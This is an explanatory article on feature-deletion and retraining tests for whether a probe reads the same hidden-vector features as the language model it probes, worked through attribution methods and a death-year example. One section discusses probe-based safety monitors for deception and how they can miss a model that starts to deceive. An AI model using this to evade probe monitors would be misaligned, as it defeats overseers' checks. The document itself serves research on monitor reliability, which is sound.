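# Feature-removal and retrain tests for whether a probe and a language model rely on the same internal features

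## Probes, features and what it means to rely on the same ones

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that predicts some property from the internal activations of a larger neural network whose weights stay fixed. Researchers use probes to find out what information a language model carries partway through its processing, such as the tense of a sentence, the location of a city, or whether a statement is true. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses the same part of the activation to produce its answer. One way to investigate this is to rank the parts of the activation by their importance to the model's answer, delete the less important ones, and see whether the probe still works, with or without retraining. The conclusions such a test can support depend on what counts as a "part" and what it means to rely on one.

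### Two readers of one vector

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, the hidden vector, for each token. Cut the network at some layer and it falls into two parts. The first, $\phi$, turns the text $x$ into a hidden vector $\phi(x)$. The second, $\psi$, turns that vector into an answer:

$$f(x) = \psi(\phi(x))$$

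The probe is a second reader of $\phi(x)$. It maps the same vector to a prediction of its own and bypasses $\psi$ entirely. (Strictly, $\psi$ receives the vectors at all token positions, while a probe usually gets only one of them, so the two readers do not have quite the same input.)

Death years are a convenient running example. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models, and saved the hidden vector at the name's last token. These models process text from left to right, so that vector is the first that can reflect the whole name. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, reused the names to study whether a probe and a model share features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Return the death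 year of George Washington" and fitted probes to a vector of 4,096 numbers from layer 25 of 32. This gives two estimated death years for each figure, one that the model writes and one that the probe computes.

The linear probe's estimate is

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, one per number in the hidden vector, and $b$ is a constant. Ridge regression, the usual fitting method, picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

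$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w \cdot \phi(x_i) - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

with $y_i$ the true death year of figure $i$. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises large weights, which limits how far a probe with thousands of weights can simply memorise its training names.

Two scores measure how well the probe predicts death years for names it has not seen. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in true death years that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average year for everyone. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the predictions with the true order, so a probe that dated every death exactly 200 years late would have a perfect rank correlation but an $R^2$ below 1.

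Gurnee and Tegmark obtained an $R^2$ of 0.785 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.835 with the 70-billion-parameter one. A probe can score this high without predicting death years precisely. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reproduced the smaller model's result and found a median error of 95 years. The death years span almost 2,800 years, so placing a figure in the right century accounts for nearly all the variation. Within a century, the predictions barely followed the true order (a correlation of 0.12), so the probe mostly recovers the century of death. A model needs finer information to answer 1799 rather than 1750 for Washington, and a linear probe recovers very little of it from that vector.

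### What counts as a feature

In the simplest sense, a feature is one coordinate of the hidden vector, one of its 4,096 numbers. Wang and colleagues rank and delete features of this kind. Coordinates are convenient because they form a fixed list and each is easy to set to zero.

They are also partly arbitrary. *QuaRot* (2024), which presents a method for running language models at low numerical precision, builds on a theorem that rotating the vectors passing between a transformer's blocks, and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match, leaves the output exactly the same. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) restates the argument. The probe's weights can be adjusted in the same way. If a rotation $Q$ turns $\phi(x)$ into $Q\phi(x)$, then the weights $Qw$ give the old predictions, because $(Qw)\cdot(Q\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$. The ridge penalty also stays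 the same, since rotation preserves length.

So a rotation can leave both readers' outputs unchanged while changing every coordinate. Suppose a model encodes the century of death entirely in coordinate 1. A 45-degree rotation in the plane of coordinates 1 and 2 spreads it equally across both. An experimenter who keeps only the most important coordinate will then get different results from two models that behave identically. A trained model's coordinates may still concentrate information usefully, but any finding of the form "the top 20% of coordinates suffice" depends on the coordinate system as well as the model.

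A feature can instead be a direction, which is a weighted combination of coordinates. The probe's $w$ is one example. Defining features as directions avoids the dependence on coordinates, but there are infinitely many directions, so the experimenter has to choose which to test.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes that choice by learning. It is a separate network that rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary, $\phi(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given text. Each dictionary entry is a latent. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Putting the sum into the probe's formula gives

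$$w \cdot \phi(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

so a latent moves the probe's output to the extent that it is active and its direction lines up with $w$. A researcher can list the latents the probe reads, list separately the ones that matter to the model's answer, and compare. The rewriting loses something, though. In this case the reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals, and whatever the dictionary misses, neither list can contain.

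### Four claims

Write $F$ for some set of features, of whichever kind. Discussions of probes often slide between four claims:

- **Decodability:** some probe can predict the property from $\phi(x)$.
- **Probe reliance:** this particular probe's prediction depends on $F$.
- **Model reliance:** the model's answer depends on $F$, so that changing $F$ while the model runs would change the answer.
- **Shared reliance:** the probe's prediction and the model's answer both depend on the same $F$.

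A probe can predict death years accurately without relying on the features the model uses. Wang and colleagues found that a linear probe also predicts a figure's year of birth well from the same kind of vector. Lifespans are short compared with a range of 2,800 years, so a probe that used only birth-year features would still have a very high $R^2$ on death years. When asked when Washington died, the model could use a different set of features that hold the death year itself. The death year would be decodable and both would give sensible answers, but the probe and the model would rely on none of the same features, and the probe's score would not reveal this.

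Philosophers of representation make a similar distinction. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the weakest concept of representation as any internal state that carries information about something, whether or not it influences behaviour; in that sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter standard from Harding (2023), under which the system must also use the information to perform its task. Decoding information from a model's internal state shows only that the state meets the weak standard. For a probe and the model to rely on the same features, the model must use the information those features carry to perform its task, and the probe must read those same features.

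### Why decodability does not settle the matter

Part of the reason is that the ridge formula contains the hidden vectors and the true death years but not $\psi$. If we replaced the second half of the model with a function that answers "1900" to every question, the probe's weights and score would stay the same. Belinkov (2021), in the survey *Probing Classifiers*, describes this disconnect as one of the method's main limitations. Researchers train the probe after the model, without using the task the model was trained for. Belinkov reports mixed evidence for the assumption, made in some earlier work, that a linear probe finds the features the network uses because the probe is simple. In one experiment, using a probe to adjust hidden states improved the model's subject-verb agreement. In another, removing properties that probes could predict well did not necessarily harm the model's performance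 much.

Barenholtz's comparison supports the same point without a language model. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. Predicting death year from the average of the vectors for the words in a name gave an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same names. The entry vectors have an advantage because each is already matched to the right person. Still, death year can be decoded from a table of fixed vectors even though the table does not answer questions.

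Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, challenged the inference by training models on tasks that did not need a property and then probing for it. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. From MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so that tense could not help to tell the three classes apart. They built one similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. On each set they trained sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a vector, and then fitted a probe for the property that had been useless in training. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the unfiltered data.

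The results below are for an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property probed | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, property held constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
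| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

When the task no longer required the property, the probe's accuracy fell by less than a point. The largest drop among all the encoders with pretrained word vectors was 2.6 points. A likely explanation is that the word vectors already carry tense and number from their own earlier training. The right-hand columns partly support this, since starting from random word vectors lowers accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 points. But accuracy remains above chance, and it is still about the same whether or not the task needed the property.

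The automatic tense labels agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so the filtering probably missed some sentences in other tenses. A second experiment avoids this problem by using made-up strings of the letters a and b. The task was to check whether two strings begin with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, even though the c carried no information about the task. Detection got worse as they shrank the encoder's vector, while accuracy on the task held steady, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information it doesn't need.

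These encoders were small and were not transformers, and only part of the result carries over to language models. A language model trains on predicting the next token of almost any text, so almost every property is useful to it somewhere. But its vectors still hold more than any one answer needs. Gurnee and Tegmark remark that, at the end of a name, training favours a vector that can be used to answer any question that might follow. Such a vector will hold a lot that isn't used to answer the question actually asked.

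Transformers show this gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets correctly. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the depth directions from the hidden vector did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the one matching bracket cut accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further interventions suggested that the attention step does take in some of the decodable structure, so calling it "unused" would be too strong. Results vary in full-sized language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that hierarchical relations between concepts were linearly decodable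 in all four models tested, but the directions it identified often only weakly controlled the output of one of them, Qwen3 14B.

Conversely, a probe's failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the features in question. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer vectors that influenced the answer even though a linear probe could read the count from them only weakly.

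### Reading a probe as a report

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the probe and the model rely on the same features. Someone who only wants to predict the years in which people died, for names much like those in the training set, can use any features that predict those years.

Whether a probe and a model rely on the same features matters when people treat the probe's output as a report of what the model is acting on, as they increasingly do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from diagnostic tools to safety monitors that watch for high-stakes interactions or deceptive intent, often with less compute than a classifier that reads the text. If the probe and the model rely on different features, the monitor works only as long as those features happen to vary together. A new kind of prompt or further training can break that link. The model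 may then start to deceive without any change in the features the probe reads, and the monitor will miss it.

High accuracy on a test set does not show what a truth probe is tracking. When a model answers honestly, the correct answer and the answer it is about to give coincide, so a probe fitted only on honest behaviour could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends also fitting such probes on deceptive examples, where labelled ones exist. It reports that probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones did not consistently rank actual lying in a game the model played. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Choosing between these explanations requires finding out which features the probe reads and whether the model's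 answer depends on them.

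## How features are ranked by their importance to the model

Both deletion tests start by ranking the features in $\phi(x)$ by how much each contributed to the model's answer. These contributions have to be computed from $\psi$, the part of the model that turns $\phi(x)$ into an answer. If they were computed from the probe instead, a test would only confirm that the probe works on the features it weights most heavily.

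The most direct way to score a feature is to replace it with zero, run $\psi$ again and see how far the output falls. Write $h$ for the vector $\phi(x)$, $h_{\setminus i}$ for the same vector with zero in place of feature $i$, and $m$ for a single number that summarises the output, such as the model's score for the answer "1799". The leave-one-out score of feature $i$ is

$$m(h) - m(h_{\setminus i})$$

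*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats leave-one-out as the reference that faster methods should approximate. Scoring 4,096 coordinates for each of 37,539 historical figures with leave-one-out would take about 154 million runs of $\psi$. Faster methods run the model forward once and save $h$. They can then score every coordinate of $h$ in a single backward pass from $m$ through the layers of $\psi$.

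### Gradients

The gradient $\partial m / \partial h_i$ is the rate at which $m$ changes when $h_i$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives an estimate of the leave-one-out score:

$$m(h) - m(h_{\setminus i}) \approx h_i \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}$$

Researchers call the right-hand side "gradient times activation." The estimate is exact if $m$ is linear in $h_i$, but it can be badly wrong if $m$ levels off. Suppose $m$ equals $h_1$ up to a ceiling of 1, and $h_1 = 3$. A small change in $h_1$ has no effect on $m$, so the gradient and the score are both zero. Yet replacing $h_1$ with zero would lower $m$ from 1 to 0.

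Integrated gradients gets round this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline vector $h'$ to $h$:

$$s_i = (h_i - h'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\big(h' + \alpha (h - h')\big)\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first third of the line and 0 over the rest, so the score is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, which is correct. The scores of all the features add up to $m(h) - m(h')$. In practice, researchers sample a few points along the line. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ten points, which takes ten backward passes.

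### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then divides each neuron's share among the layer before that, and so on. The shares, called relevances, obey a conservation rule. If $R_i^{l}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, then

$$\sum_i R_i^{l-1} = \sum_j R_j^{l}$$

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the method to transformers, and Wang and colleagues used their version to rank features in the death-year experiment. It has a separate rule for each kind of operation in the model. Where a layer computes weighted sums $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum:

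$$R_i^{l-1} = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j^{l}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Relevance passes back unchanged through functions that act on one number at a time and through normalisation steps, which rescale the vector.

Attention is harder. In an attention step, the model gives every token position $j$ a set of weights $A_{ji}$ over the positions $i$ it can draw on, and uses them to add up vectors $V_i$ from those positions: $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$. Each term is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. AttnLRP gives half of the term's relevance to each. For the weights,

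$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp})$$

and the values $V_{ip}$ get the same expression summed over $j$ instead of $p$.

The weights themselves come from a softmax, a function that turns raw scores $x_i$ into positive weights $s_i$ that add up to 1. The rule for passing relevance back through it is

$$R_i^{l-1} = x_i \Big( R_i^{l} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{l} \Big)$$

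For example, a softmax turns raw scores of 2 and 0 into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first raw score receives $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$ and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 goes to a "bias" that belongs to neither input. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that part of a softmax's output does not come from its inputs, since it produces equal weights even when they are all zero. Conservation therefore holds at a softmax only if the bias counts as a recipient. *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing LRP methods for transformers also violate conservation by overlooking positional encoding, the information about token order.

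The backward pass assigns a relevance to every neuron it goes through, so it gives the scores for the coordinates of $h$ without extra computation. These scores need not add up to $m$, because $h$ belongs to one token and the vectors at other tokens in the same layer also receive some of the relevance. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains that the whole calculation can run as one modified gradient-times-activation pass.

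### An example with three features

Let $m = h_1 h_2 + h_3$ and $h = (2, 3, 4)$, so $m = 10$. The LRP row uses the proportional rule for the sum and the equal split for the product.

| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| LRP | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

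The product $h_1 h_2$ contributes 6, and removing either factor removes the whole contribution. Leave-one-out therefore assigns 6 to each factor. Integrated gradients and LRP divide the 6 between the two factors, which moves $h_3$ from last place to first.

The better order depends on how many features the experimenter deletes. Deleting only $h_1$ does more damage than deleting only $h_3$, but keeping only $h_3$ preserves an output of 4, while keeping only $h_1$ preserves nothing. The tests delete many features at once, so a good leave-one-out score may not be the right guide to which features to keep.

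LRP has another weakness that the table doesn't show. Its scores depend partly on how a network carries out a computation, as well as on what it computes. You et al. give the example of the product $2 \times 3 \times 4$. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, the equal split gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and each leave-one-out score is 24 either way.

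### Choices that change the order

Two researchers can use the same method on the same model and get different rankings, partly because they chose a different $m$. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its raw score for the wrong one. For questions about state capitals, they used the sum of the five highest raw scores for the next token. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) ranked neurons by their effect on the gap between two sets of possible opening words in a reply. Shortening one set from five words to two left 78–86% of the top 50 neurons in place, while replacing the word that defined the other set left only 30%.

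Ranking features for death years also requires choosing which of the model's answers to explain. Wang and colleagues asked each question about 20 times, and a model may answer "1799" one time and "1796" another. They expect different answers to trace back to different features, and therefore expect a larger number of important features in total for a person whose death year the model gives inconsistently. A ranking computed from the wrong answer, "1796", shows which features led the model to that answer, but the probe was trained on the correct year.

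The ranking also depends on whether features are ordered by signed score or by absolute value. If $h_3$ in the example changes from 4 to −4, the output falls to 2 and $h_3$ scores −4 under every method. With integrated gradients or LRP, a signed ranking then puts $h_3$ last, and a ranking by absolute value puts it first. A signed ranking is useful for finding what supports an answer, but it is a poor fit for a test of reliance, because low-first deletion would begin with the features that count most against the answer, and the model relies on those too.

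Papers differ in whether they keep the sign of a feature's score when ranking. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by signed score to find those that support the correct verb. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages absolute values. Liu and colleagues report that deleting 50 neurons chosen without regard to sign had less effect than deleting 10, because some of the extra neurons worked in the opposite direction. Their unsigned ranking also ignored how strongly each neuron's output contributes to the answer, so sign may not explain the whole difference.

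The ranking also depends on the baseline. Suppose a coordinate equals 10 for every historical figure. It may get a very high score against a baseline of zero, but it scores zero against its own average because it never departs from that average. A constant coordinate cannot help a probe distinguish death years, so a zero baseline can fill the top of the ranking with features that are useless to the probe even though $\psi$ relies on them.

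Finally, the researcher must decide whether to rank features once for the whole dataset or separately for each example. Yao and colleagues averaged scores over 400 pairs of sentences to get a single ranking. The average depends on whether scores keep their signs. A feature that scores +5 on half the examples and −5 on the other half has an average score of 0 but an average absolute score of 5. Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons separately for each state-capital question, keeping those whose score was at least 0.5% of the total output. They kept 257 neurons for a question about the state containing Dallas.

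Ranking features separately for each example more closely reflects what the model did on that example. But different names then keep different features, and the pattern of deletions can leak information to a retrained probe. Wang and colleagues define a separate score vector for each input, but do not specify in the main text whether they sorted by absolute value or whether they used one mask for all names.

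### Checking a ranking against the model

An importance score is a prediction about what would happen if the feature were gone, and researchers can test it by deleting features while the model runs. Deleting the top of the list should change the answer. Deleting the bottom should leave it alone. Arora and colleagues measure the second effect with a score they call faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(\text{top features kept}) - m(\text{none kept})}{m(\text{all kept}) - m(\text{none kept})}$$

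A faithfulness of 1 means the kept features preserve the whole effect. Arora and colleagues replaced deleted features with their average values, because zeros can produce vectors unlike any the model normally computes. They worked mainly with neurons in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping about 200 of these neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1 on verb agreement. They ranked the neurons using a modified gradient similar to LRP. This method beat integrated gradients in almost every setting and needed a tenth of the backward passes.

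The kind of feature also made a large difference. With integrated gradients, they needed about 100 times fewer features when ranking the neurons inside the blocks than when ranking the coordinates of the blocks' outputs. They attribute this to each inner neuron having its own nonlinear function, which encourages information to align with individual neurons. The output coordinates have no such function, so importance may be more spread out across them.

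Yao and colleagues treat importance scores only as hypotheses. They look for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that passes two tests on sentences not used for ranking. Replacing the neurons' values with averages must remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb, and copying in values from a sentence with the opposite subject number must move the preference at least halfway to the other verb. At one point in the training of Pythia-1B, a small research model with about 131,000 MLP neurons, 21 neurons were enough to pass both tests.

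Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, ranked SAE latents with a method called GradSAE, which multiplies each latent's gradient by its activation and averages the result over the input tokens. They applied it to layer 9 of Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using reading-comprehension questions that the model already answered correctly. Then they deleted the top or bottom $K$ latents among those with positive scores and counted how many answers still matched exactly. For comparison, they also ranked latents by average activation alone, which doesn't take the answer into account. In the last column, $K$ is half the number of latents active at the final token.

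| Latents deleted | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, GradSAE | 80.5% | 51.2% | 39.5% | 37.8% | 30.6% |
| Top, activation only | 94.8% | 91.8% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 53.4% |
| Bottom, GradSAE | 100% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Bottom, activation only | 100% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

One latent chosen by GradSAE changed about a fifth of the answers, and ten changed almost half. The gradient clearly improves the top of the ranking, but at the bottom the two rankings are almost indistinguishable, and the one that ignores the answer does slightly better. Finding that deleting low-scoring latents is harmless therefore doesn't show that the gradient helped, so low-first deletion also needs a check at the top of the ranking.

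Shu and colleagues also tried replacing the top latents with those from a different question about the same passage. Replacing ten latents worked best, but the model still gave the other question's answer only 8.0% of the time, so latents can be necessary for an answer without being enough to produce it.

AttnLRP does better on some of these checks than on others. Achtibat and colleagues deleted input tokens from passages given to Llama 2 7B, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, compared with 7.85 for an older variant of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, 4.05 for integrated gradients, 0.18 for gradient times activation and −0.07 for a random order. But You and colleagues found that the older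 variant agreed better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out in BERT, an earlier language model, on two sets of reviews. The older variant's advantage came mostly from the middle and late layers.

Both of these comparisons concern input tokens. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares how several methods rank parts inside the model, specifically whole attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) and MLP blocks. AttnLRP's rankings resembled those from direct interventions, and weaker gradient methods differed from them mainly on the MLP blocks. This gives some support for using AttnLRP on hidden vectors, but it does not establish that AttnLRP ranks 4,096 individual coordinates correctly.

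The best method also varies from model to model. Liu and colleagues' perturbation method needs no gradients. It runs a prompt and an altered version of it, then multiplies each neuron's change in activation by how strongly the neuron's output pushes towards one kind of reply. They compared this method with a plain gradient, gradient times activation and integrated gradients on six models. For each ranking, they deleted the top neurons and measured how much the gap between the two kinds of reply shrank. With ten neurons deleted, their method did best on two of the four Qwen models, and one of the gradient methods did best on each Llama model. With fifty deleted, integrated gradients did best on four of the six models.

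Liu and colleagues suggest that gradients find generally important neurons, while perturbation finds those specific to a behaviour. This is not entirely convincing, because the gradients they describe are of the same behavioural gap. Whatever the reason, success on one model is weak evidence that a ranking method will work on another. It is safest to delete the top-ranked features from the model under study and check that its answers change. In their main text, Wang and colleagues report how deletion affected the probe's predictions, but not how it affected the model's own answers.

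### Rankings drawn from the probe

A probe can also be used to rank features. In a linear probe, coordinate $i$ contributes $w_i h_i$ to the prediction, which is the coordinate's gradient-times-activation score when the probe's output replaces $m$. The calculation does not involve $\psi$, so the scores cannot show which features the model uses.

Researchers have nonetheless often used such rankings to judge which features matter to the model. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) trained a classifier on a network's hidden vectors and used it to pick out the neurons that capture linguistic properties. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) describe two problems with this general approach. Researchers usually evaluate the ranking with the same probe that produced it, so they cannot separate a good ranking from a good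 probe. The ranking also reflects the information the vector encodes, which Antverg and Belinkov show is not the same as the information the model uses.

The probe's ranking can differ from a ranking based on $\psi$ when features are redundant. Suppose two coordinates hold identical copies of the century of death, and $\psi$ reads only one of them. Ridge regression gives both copies the same weight, because splitting a weight evenly minimizes the sum of squares, so the probe ranks them equally. A ranking based on $\psi$ puts the copy that $\psi$ reads near the top and gives the other a score of zero.

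## The two tests step by step

After ranking the features by their importance to the model's answer, the researcher deletes some of them and scores the probe on the rest. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested whether maps of pixel importance were right about a classifier by altering parts of an image in the order each map gave. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of deletion for another purpose, taking the ranking from $\psi$ but scoring the probe.

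### Remove and test

1. Split the names into a training set and a test set. Wang and colleagues put a fifth of their data in the test set and held back part of the training set for choosing the ridge penalty $\lambda$.
2. Fit the probe to the full vectors of the training names. Record its $R^2$ and rank correlation on the test names.
3. Rank the features by their importance to the model's answer.
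4. Choose a retained fraction, such as 20%. In every test vector, replace the other features with zero or with their average over the training names.
5. Run the original probe on the masked test vectors, leaving $w$ and $b$ as they were, and record both scores again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at several retained fractions. At each one, also run a random control, using several randomly chosen feature sets of the same size.

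### Remove and retrain

1. Split the data, fit a probe to the full vectors and rank the features, as in the first three steps above. The full probe now serves only as a benchmark.
2. Choose a retained fraction and mask the same features in the training vectors as well as the test vectors.
3. Fit a new probe to the masked training vectors, choosing $\lambda$ afresh.
4. Score the new probe on the masked test vectors.
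5. Repeat from step 2, with a new probe for every retained fraction and every random feature set.

The second procedure adapts ROAR ("remove and retrain") from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which retrained the network itself after each deletion. Retraining a network is slow. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), evaluating one importance method on small images took about 3,900 seconds with retraining and 18 without. A linear probe is a single regression, so retraining it is fast and there is rarely a reason to run only one of the tests.

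If the importance scores measure how much each feature contributes to the correct answer, ranking features on the test names lets those people's true death years influence which features are kept. Ranking on the training names avoids this, but only if the researcher uses the same mask for every name.

A single mask could lose information, since different names could depend on different features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) give some idea of how much in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They scored SAE latents from GPT-2 Small by their contribution to a probe for the sentiment of film reviews, then deleted latents one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". With a linear probe, scores computed separately for each review had an average correlation of 0.41 with the size of the effect, while scores averaged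 over all reviews had a correlation of −0.27. But many latents near the top of the averaged ranking were inactive in any given review, and deleting an inactive latent does nothing. Among active latents, the averaged scores did no worse (0.29 against 0.20 for the separate scores), though the separate scores still predicted the direction of the effect better. So most of the separate scores' apparent advantage in ranking latents by importance came from identifying which ones were active. This matters less for coordinates, which are rarely exactly zero.

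### Four tests, four questions

Either procedure can delete features in either order. Low-first deletion keeps the features that matter most to the model, and high-first deletion removes them. This makes four tests:

| | Remove and test | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-first** | Does the original probe still predict death years from the model's most important features alone? | Can a newly fitted probe predict death years from the model's most important features alone? |
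| **High-first** | Does the original probe still predict death years without the model's most important features? | Can a newly fitted probe predict death years without the model's most important features? |

Only the remove-and-test test evaluates the original probe. Remove-and-retrain replaces it with a new probe, so a good score shows that the death year can be decoded from the remaining features, whether or not the original probe used them. A researcher who wants to know what a particular safety monitor relies on needs to test the original probe unchanged.

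The two deletion orders also complement each other. If the original probe relies entirely on the model's 100 most important coordinates, low-first deletion doesn't change its predictions until it reaches those coordinates, apart from a possible constant shift. High-first deletion makes the predictions worse from the start. If the probe does well in both orders, the model's top-ranked features are enough for it, but it also works without them. Low-first deletion alone, the only order Wang and colleagues report, cannot distinguish these cases.

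The four tests can disagree about which importance method is best. Rong and colleagues used each test to rank eight methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, replacing deleted pixels with a fixed value. The rankings from low-first and high-first deletion were uncorrelated (−0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). The rankings with and without retraining were only weakly correlated (0.15 for high-first deletion and 0.09 for low-first). When they replaced each deleted pixel with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours, all four correlations rose to between 0.58 and 0.94. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the replacement value. Averaging neighbours doesn't carry over directly to a hidden vector, because adjacent coordinates have no special relationship, but the choice of replacement still matters.

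### What a mask does to a fixed linear probe

Write $h$ for the hidden vector, $K$ for the set of features kept and $D$ for the set deleted. The full probe computes

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{i \in K} w_i h_i + \sum_{i \in D} w_i h_i$$

Replacing the features in $D$ with zero deletes the second sum and changes nothing else:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{zero}} = b + \sum_{i \in K} w_i h_i$$

Deleting a feature with a weight of zero therefore has no effect on the probe, however important the feature is to the model. The deleted terms can also cancel out. If one feature adds 30 years to a prediction and another subtracts 30, deleting both leaves the prediction unchanged, although deleting either one alone would have changed it.

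Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, cut dimensions out of their vectors instead of zeroing them because they worried that zeroing would affect dimensions with very different values unevenly. For a linear probe, the two operations have the same effect, since a zero adds nothing to the sum. Their worry applies to both, because removing a feature with a large average value takes a large amount away from every prediction.

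Mean replacement avoids this. If $\mu_i$ is the average of feature $i$, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y}_{\text{mean}} = b + \sum_{i \in K} w_i h_i + \sum_{i \in D} w_i \mu_i$$

Masking the features in $D$ lowers the probe's prediction by $\sum_{i \in D} w_i (h_i - \mu_i)$. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that several attribution methods, including integrated gradients and gradient times input, reduce to $w_i(h_i - \text{baseline}_i)$ for a linear probe. The drop in the prediction is therefore the sum of the masked features' attribution scores, with the replacement value $\mu_i$ as the baseline.

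When every name has the same mask, zero and mean replacement differ by a constant, $c = \sum_{i \in D} w_i \mu_i$. Suppose a deleted coordinate averages 10 and the probe gives it a weight of 50 years per unit. Zeroing it makes every prediction 500 years earlier. Mean replacement causes no overall shift. Either way the order of the predictions is the same, so the rank correlation is too, but $R^2$ is not. If the full probe's errors average zero, then

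$$R^2_{\text{zero}} = R^2_{\text{mean}} - \frac{c^2}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

Shifting every prediction by one standard deviation of the true death years lowers $R^2$ by 1, for example from 0.90 to −0.10, which is worse than guessing the average year for everyone.

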